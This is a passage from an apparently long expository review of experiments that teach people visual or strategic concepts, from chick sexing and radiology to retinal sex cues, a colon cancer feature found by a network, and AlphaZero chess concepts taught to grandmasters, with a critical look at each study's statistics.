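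Kellman, Krasne and colleagues have built this kind of practice into online courses. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes their perceptual and adaptive learning modules, which show students examples of several diseases and adjust to their answers, without relying on explicit instruction. According to the summary by Chen and colleagues, medical students using one module had to tell normal from diseased skin tissue in 261 microscope images, and their accuracy rose by about 13% after a median of 15 minutes.

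Larger gains can have other causes. *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* reports that students' accuracy rose from 65.6% to 93.8%, but they were taking a three-and-a-half-week dermatology course at the same time. Repeating a module had a small effect compared with the change over the course.

There is less evidence on how long the learning lasts. Neither the hip study nor the lung study retested people weeks after the training. In a study published by SPIE, a society for optics and photonics, eight first-year residents repeated their training after 87 days. Their scores were lower than the first time, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only eight people, the study could easily have missed a substantial loss of skill.

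### A minute of instruction in chick sexing

Egg producers need to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, so that they don't spend money feeding the males. The visible difference is in a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers look at it for about half a second and sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey reports in *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) that many say they have no idea how they decide.

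*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) set out to discover what professional chick sexers see. Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 photographs on and off for almost twenty years without finding how the sexes differed. The researchers then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. They compared the circled parts and saw that a bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him sketches of these shapes.

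To test whether this was enough to teach the skill, they asked 36 students and faculty members to sort the photographs, half of which showed males. Participants at one university then spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to find the bump and described the male's as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and the female's as pointed or flat. Sixteen people at another university received no instruction. Both groups then sorted the same photographs again in a different order, and nobody was told which answers were right. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years' experience, also sorted the photographs.

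| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the page | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices without instruction | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | |

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterward. In the appendicitis study, the corresponding correlation between novices and radiologists was only 0.22 after five days of examples, partly because the radiologists made so few mistakes.

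The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The photographs came from articles illustrating rare and difficult types, and the professionals never misjudged the most common types. Weighting the results by how often each type occurs raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the instructed novices' score to 89.8%. Professionals also normally handle a live chick and can change the shape of the bump by squeezing it. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals on the job.

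The 84% may also overstate how much the page teaches. Biederman and Shiffrar found the rule by studying the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so the rule may work less well on others. The two groups of novices came from different universities, but this can hardly explain a gain of over 23 points in one group and a loss of 5 in the other.

The professionals estimated that they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and a little over three years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct answer and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer needed over 97% accuracy to earn anything and would have lost 80 cents on every 100 chicks at 95%. A page of instruction can replace the practice people need to discover the main cue, but they still need practice to recognise exceptions and handle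 the birds.

It also requires somebody to name the cue. *What do radiologists look for?* (Alexander, Waite and colleagues, 2020) notes that the precise features expert radiologists use are still unknown. Carlson could not have written the page alone either, but he could circle where to look, and Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule by comparing what was inside his circles. A neural network's highlights are much like those circles, so an experimenter could try to work out a rule from them in the same way, then teach it to new people and test it on new images.

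Naming the cues to look for does not always help. *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners* cites evidence that novices learn to detect melanoma from benign and malignant examples shown side by side, while teaching them to check a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter (the ABCD rule) has little effect. Biederman and Shiffrar argue that people easily see whether a shape is convex or concave, but are slow and inaccurate at judging length or degree of curvature. The ABCD rule may have little effect because it requires several judgments of degree.

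### What these results say about a new concept

The accuracy novices reach on new images is a lower bound, allowing for sampling error, on what people like them can be taught about the category. In the appendicitis study, people who heard only whether they were right reached about 60% on new images, and people who also saw an arrow reached 72%. Six members of the researchers' laboratory, who were used to perceptual experiments, reached about 85% with arrows. Radiologists scored over 90%, though they had years of medical training as well as practice. An experimenter who had run only the version without arrows might have concluded that novices could not learn to recognise appendicitis.

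None of these figures is an upper bound on what people can learn, because a better lesson may exist. Experts' scores are not an upper bound either, since novices outscored professionals on the chick photographs. In the hip-fracture study, the scores of the top five students show what some people can learn from about 1,100 images, but an average person may need many more or may never reach those scores.

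A lower bound for fractures or tumours does not apply to a category that a neural network has discovered. Human experts defined these medical categories and marked the examples, so people could already see at least some of the signs. A network may rely on something people cannot see, or on something easy that nobody has looked for. People kept chickens for centuries before anyone found a visible way to sex day-old chicks in the 1920s, yet the main cue can be described on one page.

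The medical studies are more useful as a guide to how much training to give. Their participants saw each category between 100 and 720 times, while crowdworkers in the twenty-image sessions saw each one four to seven times. Short sessions can be enough when the signs are easy to see. People taught by EXPLAIN sorted 72% of retinal scans correctly into three categories after 20 images. But the lung study's participants started at chance and were still well short of reliable after 720 trials.

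An experiment can also easily end too early. In the three groups that Sha and colleagues tested every day, the average d′ on images outside the training set was 0.56 after the first day, 0.55 after the second, 0.62 after the third and 0.85 after the fourth. These averages are noisy, but someone who stopped after three days could have taken the first three for a plateau.

For a concept that people don't pick up quickly, a reasonable first attempt would be 800 trials over five days, with the relevant region marked after each answer. In the appendicitis study, this took about two hours per person. At the $15 an hour that Talbot and colleagues paid, it would cost about $30 per person, or $1,500 for a group of 50.

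## Teaching doctors features that a medical imaging model found

In two lines of research, researchers have taught doctors features that a model found. In one, eye doctors learned to judge a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which specialists did not know was possible until a neural network did it. In the other, pathologists learned to look for a pattern in colon cancer that a network had associated with a higher risk of death. In both, researchers put the network's finding into words before teaching it, so the doctors could learn only the part that the description captured.

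### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A retinal photograph shows the blood vessels at the back of the eye, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (which provides sharp central vision). In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million of these photographs to predict risk factors for heart disease. It also predicted the patient's sex, with an AUC of 0.97. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues write in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) that people who had spent their careers looking at retinas would have found this inconceivable.

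The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen photograph of a man's eye than to a randomly chosen photograph of a woman's. Suppose the network gives photographs of three men scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and photographs of two women scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The man has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

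This is different from accuracy on single photographs, although *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) treats an AUC of 0.97 as an accuracy of 97%. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, then

accuracy on single photographs = Φ(z(AUC) / √2)

where z is the function used to calculate d′ and Φ reverses it. An AUC of 0.97 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. For the network that Korot and colleagues trained, with an AUC of 0.93, the formula gives 85%, close to the actual 86.5%.

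Other researchers have repeated the result with less data. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore. *Learning from small data* (Berk, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) averaged the scores of several networks to make better use of a small collection. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on only a few thousand photographs, to study how it worked and teach people the findings.

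| Network | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | About 1.8 million | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | 0.94 per person, 0.87 per photograph |
| Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.73 and 0.66 on two collections |
| Berk and colleagues | 1,746 | 0.72 |

To test whether specialists could do the same, Delavari and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs were right 52.0% of the time. Neither result differed significantly from guessing. These scores can be compared directly with the networks' AUCs, because the AUC is also a success rate on pairs.

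### The first attempts to find the cue

In 2020, Yamashita and colleagues measured retinal features they had chosen from clinical knowledge, including the shape of the optic disc, the angles between blood vessels and the colour of the area around the disc. A regression formula that combined the measurements reached an AUC of 0.78, though Berk and colleagues give 0.615 for what appears to be the same classifier. The paper's title says that humans can use these factors, but the formula did the classifying.

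Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's group tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant even if men and women did not differ. They add that because the measurements came from clinical knowledge, a network may use entirely different features.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) published a reply to Yamashita's paper, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. They started instead from a network, which was 82.9% accurate on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They covered each part of the image in turn with a grey square and recorded how the network's score changed, to find out which parts mattered. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did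 so in about half.

The researchers then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high confidence, and noticed that the angles between the main vessels differed between men and women. This agreed with Yamashita's findings. They also used the network to test a biological explanation, that women's retinas might show a pattern because each of their cells switches off one of its two X chromosomes. They rejected this idea after the network classified photographs from 33 of 36 people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome, as female.

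Dieck and colleagues chose to teach the angle that is easiest to see, between the upper and lower veins on the nose side of the disc. In an online quiz, they explained this cue, gave people 50 practice photographs with feedback, and tested them on 50 more without feedback. The published total is 210 participants, though the 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others add up to 220. Participants averaged 54%, significantly better than guessing but far below the network's 82.9%. The ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants.

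The top scores of around 70% are weak evidence that some people had learned the skill. If everyone's true accuracy were 54%, three or four people out of 210 would score 70% or more on a 50-question test by luck. The angle may be a poor cue by itself, or people may be unable to judge it precisely. Dieck and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the network also relies on features that nobody has identified.

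### Testing the network's suggestions before teaching them

Delavari and colleagues added statistical testing between studying the network and teaching people. They looked at heat maps showing which regions affected the network's answers, and at photographs that a program had altered to raise the network's "male" or "female" score. When making a retina look male, the program tended to add thick, vessel-like tubes and make the optic disc sharper and more prominent. From these observations, they listed 14 differences that they could measure in real photographs.

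They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly between men and women. They then measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five still differed significantly after correction for the number of tests. The table gives the difference between the men's and women's averages in standard deviations.

| Feature in men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
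|---|---|---|
| More branches in the vessel network | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More points where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The differences shrank because choosing the largest results from a small sample favors results that are large partly by chance. An experimenter who had stopped after the first 100 photographs would have taught four false cues and overestimated the true ones. The five cues that held up are less independent than they look, since three of them measure the size and complexity of the same vessel network.

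The lesson took about 15 minutes. People read a presentation that described and illustrated the differences, then practised on 50 pairs with the correct answer highlighted after each choice. They took the 100-pair test before and after the lesson, without feedback.

| | 26 ophthalmologists | 31 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| During practice | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| After the lesson | 65.9% | 66.2% |

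The study had no untaught group, but practice alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point gain, because people received no feedback during the first test. In the chick-sexing experiment, novices who had no instruction did slightly worse the second time. The ophthalmologists' years of examining retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with how quickly Biederman and Shiffrar's novices learned once someone pointed out the cue.

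The scores also suggest that nearly everyone learned about the same amount. After the lesson, the standard deviation of scores was 4.0 points among ophthalmologists and 3.7 among novices. On a 100-question test, chance alone would produce about 4.7 points even if everyone had the same true accuracy. The average of 66% therefore did not come from a few people who had mastered the task and many who were guessing. The narrow spread also helps explain why a test of general skill at recognising objects did not predict who improved.

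What they learned is less clear. If the five measured differences were unrelated, their combined strength would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.55 standard deviations. Someone who used all five perfectly would then choose correctly in Φ(0.55 / √2) = 65% of pairs. The true limit is probably lower because three of the measures overlap heavily, yet people scored 66%. They may have judged the vessels better than the measuring software did, or learned something else from the 50 practice pairs. The test photographs may also have shown clearer differences than the 400 used for verification. Testing one group that only read the presentation and another that only practised would help to separate these explanations.

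### People compared with the networks

Delavari and colleagues' participants did about as well as the network they had learned from. The network's AUC was 0.73 on photographs from the Vancouver hospital that also supplied those used to test the 14 differences, and 0.66 on a public collection. The researchers say the similar performance is consistent with people having adopted all the knowledge the researchers had extracted from the network. But people and the network could score similarly using different rules, and the researchers did not compare their answers on the same photographs. The lesson and the test also treated the patients' true sex as the correct answer, so participants did not have to learn the network's mistakes.

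People beat chance by about 70% as much as Delavari's network did on the Vancouver photographs, but by only about a third as much as Poplin's stronger network did. Poplin's result shows that retinal photographs contain much more information about sex than people learned to use.

The two lessons differ less in effectiveness than in raw score, because choosing between two photographs is easier than judging one. By the formula above, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, compared with 54% for Dieck's quiz. The remaining gap may come from the additional cues, but the two groups also saw different photographs.

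Some of the information that people missed is probably in the optic disc. When Betzler and colleagues ran their network on 649 photographs without the disc, its AUC was only 0.69. Delavari's group also suspected the disc, but nothing they proposed about its size, brightness or edge survived both rounds of testing, only what they proposed about the ring around it. The network may use a feature of the disc that nobody has thought to measure.

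Some of the information may also be hard for people to see. Korot and colleagues' network was still 77% accurate on 714 photographs that had failed a check for image quality. This doesn't prove the cue is invisible, because a photograph could fail the check because it lacks fine detail but still show the larger vessels clearly.

### Tumour cells next to fat

Unlike identifying a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, predicting how long someone with colon cancer will live has a medical use. Some patients with stage II disease benefit from chemotherapy after surgery, and doctors have trouble telling which ones. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer. They gave it data on which patients had died of the disease and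 when, but did not specify what to look for in the slides. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69 in two further groups of patients.

The researchers then tried to explain the network's risk scores. Standard features such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores between patients. The researchers used another network, which measures how similar two images look, to sort small patches of tumour into 200 groups. For each patient, they calculated how much of the tumour belonged to each group. These 200 amounts accounted for 73% of the variation in risk scores in one group of patients and 80% in the other, and ten of the amounts alone accounted for about 60%.

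Three pathologists examined and described sample patches from those ten groups. The group most strongly associated with high risk showed small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells beside fat, which Wulczyn and colleagues named the tumour adipose feature. The computer's measurement of this one feature predicted survival almost as well as the whole network, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68. Annotators could identify the feature with 87.0–95.5% accuracy.

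Wulczyn and colleagues linked their feature to the model more strongly than the retinal studies did, by showing that it is associated with high scores from the survival network itself. Delavari and colleagues showed that their five retinal features differ between men and women, but not that their network uses them. However, the groups in Wulczyn and colleagues' study came from the similarity network, so the survival network may respond to something that only overlaps with those groups.

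### Pathologists with a microscope

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), tested whether pathologists could use the feature without a computer. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, studied and discussed patches that the original project identified. They looked at further examples at different magnifications and practised on archived cases until they agreed on how to classify them. They then examined glass slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing the patients' outcomes. Each pathologist graded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

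They chose the same one of the four grades for 72% of patients. When the question was only whether the feature was widespread, they agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.69. If they had labelled patients at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 68%. L'Imperio and colleagues point out that pathologists often agree less than this on established signs. For example, earlier studies found kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer cells invading small vessels on standard slides.

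The pathologists settled their disagreements together, and the researchers compared the final grades with the patients' survival. Within two years, 25 of the 63 patients in whom the feature was widespread had died (40%), compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%). The main results are hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time. A ratio of 2 means that one group dies at twice the rate of the reference group.

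| Grade, compared with no feature | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One place | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

These ratios are adjusted for the cancer's stage, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Only the widespread feature carried a higher risk, and it still did after the researchers also adjusted for age, tumour grade and several other factors. Their planned main analysis also counted patients in the "several places" group as having the feature. The ratio was then 1.55 for death from any cause, which was statistically significant, and 1.86 for death from the cancer, which was not. The second estimate is very imprecise because only 36 patients had died of the cancer.

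This is good evidence that the pathologists learned something that predicts survival, but weaker evidence that they learned the algorithm's concept. The main text reports no comparison between their grades and the algorithm's measurements on the same slides, so the pathologists could have agreed with each other while both drawing the boundary in a different place from the algorithm. The study also had no test before the lesson, and with only two pathologists it is hard to know how well others would learn.

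Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) reports what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The feature's novelty is debatable. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) compares it with SARIFA, a sign that pathologists had found independently, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue in between. The similarity makes it more likely that the algorithm found something real, but it also means that people could notice much of the pattern without a machine.

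Later studies support the link with survival. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined more than 4,000 patients from four international groups and found direct contact between tumour and fat more often in cancers that a deep learning model rated as high-risk. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that the sign predicts worse outcomes, though every study it includes was retrospective. None of this research shows that patients live longer when their doctors use the sign to choose treatment.

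### From a model's feature to a clinical sign

The retinal and cancer projects used similar steps to turn part of a network into something a doctor could look for.

| Step | Sex from the retina | Tumour next to fat |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate what the network uses | Heat maps and altered photographs | 200 groups of similar patches, compared with risk scores |
| Name it | 14 measurable differences | Descriptions by three pathologists |
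| Verify it | Two new sets of photographs, leaving five differences | Survival in two further groups of patients |
| Teach it | 15 minutes of explanation and practice | Study and discussion of examples |
| Validate it | Improvement from 52% to 66% on pairs | Pathologists' grades compared with survival at another hospital |

A project can stall before the teaching stage if nobody can name the features the model used. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to tell men's eyes from women's in people with diabetic eye disease, which reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. This suggested that the disease may affect men and women differently, but heat maps show only where to look,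 and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know which features the networks used in those regions. A teacher could still try labelled examples, but can't write specific instructions until somebody names a feature.

Other methods may find mainly what doctors already know. In *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (2026), Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues review programs that search retinal images for anything abnormal. They conclude that these programs can find established signs of disease without labels from specialists, but tend to favour high-contrast features with clear outlines. Fainter abnormalities, which specialists are more likely to have missed, remain hard for them to detect.

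Naming a feature can also leave out most of the signal, as the gap between people and the best retinal networks suggests. An experimenter could measure how much is left out by pairing men's and women's photographs that match on every named feature. If the network still tells them apart almost as well as before, it relies mainly on something else. To test whether the network uses a named feature, the experimenter could change only that feature and see whether the network's score changes. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* describes a network that can alter the apparent age or sex of a retinal scan while preserving the person's identity and the scanner settings. DIFFusion made similar edits to signs of retinal disease.

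Keeping the settings fixed matters because a network may learn about the camera or the hospital instead of the patient. If one clinic treats mostly women and uses a brighter camera, brightness will predict sex only there. The accuracy of Korot and colleagues' network fell from 86.5% to 78.6% at a London eye hospital that used a different camera. However, most of the fall seems to have come from eye disease. Accuracy at the hospital was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea (the centre of the macula) and 69.4% for the rest.

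The five differences that Delavari and colleagues taught have not been tested in this way, because the photographs used to find and verify them all came from the hospital that had supplied part of the network's training set. Testing is most important for the darker ring around the disc in men, because Yamashita's group also found a colour difference there but Dieck's group did not, probably because Dieck's group had adjusted the contrast of its photographs before training. The way researchers prepare images can therefore affect which features they find and teach.

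The cancer feature has been tested more rigorously. Wulczyn's patients all came from one Austrian institute, so the network could have learned something about how that institute prepared or scanned its slides. But when the pathologists in Monza used an ordinary microscope to look for tumour cells beside fat on slides from a different hospital, their findings still predicted survival. Teaching people an anatomical description can remove the effect of a scanner quirk that would have misled the network, provided that researchers then check the description on patients from elsewhere.

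## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

The eye doctors and pathologists could learn only what researchers had first put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) skipped that step in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They extracted concepts from the neural network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters by showing them positions and the moves AlphaZero would play. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers could describe them only roughly.

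### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero's network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before it picks a move. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, 16,384 of them in layer 19. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, *v*, of the same length. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives *v* · *z*, a score for how strongly a position with activations *z* shows the concept. Geometrically, *v* is a direction in the space of possible activations.

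*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for this definition. It found that many concepts that human players use can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. The method would miss any concept that the network represents in a more complicated way than a single direction.

The researchers wanted concepts that explain plans, so they compared sequences of moves. From a starting position, the search produces the line that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. If the preferred line builds up some advantage, its positions should score higher on that concept at every step. The method therefore looks for the smallest weights that meet this condition:

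minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* steps of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping this sum small sets most weights to zero. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin.

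Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one step, the preferred line is ahead by 1 on the first activation and level on the others. After two steps, it is ahead by 2 on the first and behind by 1 on the second. With a required margin of 1, the weights (1, 0, 0) work, because they give leads of 1 and 2. The weights (1, −1, 0) also work, with leads of 1 and 3, but the method chooses (1, 0, 0) because its absolute values add up to 1 instead of 2.

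For plans that aim to prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because its choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred line, which gives *v* more conditions to satisfy.

Even so, with 16,384 weights to adjust and far fewer conditions, the method can almost always find a direction that separates two lines, whether or not that direction means anything in other positions. The researchers therefore search for more positions in which the same *v* satisfies all the inequalities. These positions, which they call prototypes, become the puzzles, and AlphaZero's move is the solution.

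The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, so the stronger one would take about 61% of the points in a match between them. The concepts therefore came from positions where even a slightly weaker AlphaZero would choose the wrong move.

### Novelty

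Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions that each set's activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain ideas missing from human games, and concentrated on these two layers.

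They then scored each concept by trying to rebuild its direction from the *k* main directions in each set of games:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

The error is the squared distance between the concept and the closest match those directions can produce. If 1,000 human directions leave an error of 0.5 and 1,000 AlphaZero directions leave 0.4, the novelty score is 0.1. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of *k* the researchers tried.

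This is a fairly weak requirement. A concept can pass even if human games capture it well, as long as AlphaZero's games capture it slightly better. This is expected, because the concepts came from positions in AlphaZero's games. The score also measures what appears in games, which may differ from what players know. A grandmaster can understand an idea that rarely arises, or may have come across it by studying AlphaZero. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), game-playing programs have already changed how experts approach chess and Go.

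Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new chess concept may closely resemble known ones and that judging its novelty is partly subjective. They argue that a familiar idea can still count as new when it applies to an unfamiliar arrangement of pieces.

### A weaker network as the first student

Before teaching the grandmasters, the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to a machine. The student was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training. For each concept, they chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished AlphaZero on less than 20% of the prototypes. Such a student can play chess competently but presumably hasn't learned the concept.

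They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. On the training positions, they adjusted the student to reduce

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher, π_student)

where π is the probability that a network gives to each possible move, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives two moves 70% and 30% and the student gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.58, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. The researchers then counted how often the two networks chose the same move on the test positions. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

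Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than control students. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the students trained on prototypes had made as much progress on the concept as AlphaZero had made in 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Schut and colleagues report that their method of selecting students removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts and that the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

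A concept that passes this test is unlikely to be an accident of one position, because the student has applied what it learned to positions it had not seen. That makes the filter useful when human time is scarce, but the test is much weaker evidence of whether a person could learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of its teacher, with the same architecture and early training, so it may need only a small adjustment. It also receives the teacher's probability for every move and goes through the positions dozens of times. MaxGrad likewise uses a network in place of a person, but only to choose the images. Here the network's performance determines which concepts people get a chance to learn, so the filter could exclude a concept that a grandmaster would find easy.

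Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more on random positions than control students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may teach chess better in general, perhaps because they contain clearer or harder decisions. In that case, the filter selects partly for generally instructive positions, and a student can pass without learning anything specific to the concept.

### The grandmasters' lesson

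All four grandmasters were current or former holders of world championship titles, ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. The study had three phases:

1. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again with four planned for each.

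The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept, so the players had to work that out themselves. This made the task harder than the butterfly lessons, in which learners saw the category's name after every guess.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the players spent two hours, one hour and two hours on the three phases, working at home. It also explains that a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a wrong answer. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses but makes the score depend on how someone interpreted the players' comments.

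| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 points |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 points |

The paper lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Each player studied different concepts. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

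The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but also "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where a black pawn can chase it away by advancing to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which favours White if the pawn is on h6 and loses otherwise.

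Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's position and forestall threats, but say it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also calculated how the concept relates to concepts people had already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, though these are only clues to its meaning. Unlike a pathologist, who can check whether tumour cells lie next to fat, a chess player has no comparable description to check against a position.

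### How strong the evidence is

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error does not fit their other figures. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, for a p-value of about 0.02, rather than the seven standard errors implied by the printed figures. Even this calculation treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four people.

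Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, probably doesn't explain the overall gain, because the researchers did not pick players for their low first scores and they divided the puzzles at random. Regression could help explain why the player who started with zero improved most and the one with the highest first score improved least. It also makes results for single concepts unreliable. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four on the concept with the bishop and queen moves. Someone who always had a 25% chance of solving each puzzle would go from none to at least two about 8% of the time, so this should happen by luck about once in 13 concepts.

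Practice is a more serious problem, because the study reports no human control group. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player might realise that the obvious attacking move is usually wrong and start looking for quiet alternatives, which would raise the final score on any concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already routinely search for surprising ideas. The average score of 25% in the first phase suggests that the players could still have improved by searching differently.

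The experiment with grandmasters lacked the control used with the machine students. A similar control would show half the grandmasters prototypes of the concept and the other half random AlphaZero positions, then give everyone the same test. With only four players, the researchers could instead have tested each player on another player's concepts as well as their own. Equal gains on both would suggest a general change in how players approached the puzzles.

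The scoring also makes it unclear whether players used the concept. The correct answer was AlphaZero's move, which was usually a very good one because AlphaZero plays so well. A grandmaster could therefore find it by careful calculation, just as someone who recognises a husky will often agree with an accurate classifier. Asking players whether new positions belonged to the concept, as Kim and colleagues later proposed, would test the concept more directly. It is also unclear whether better play would amount to understanding.

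### Later work

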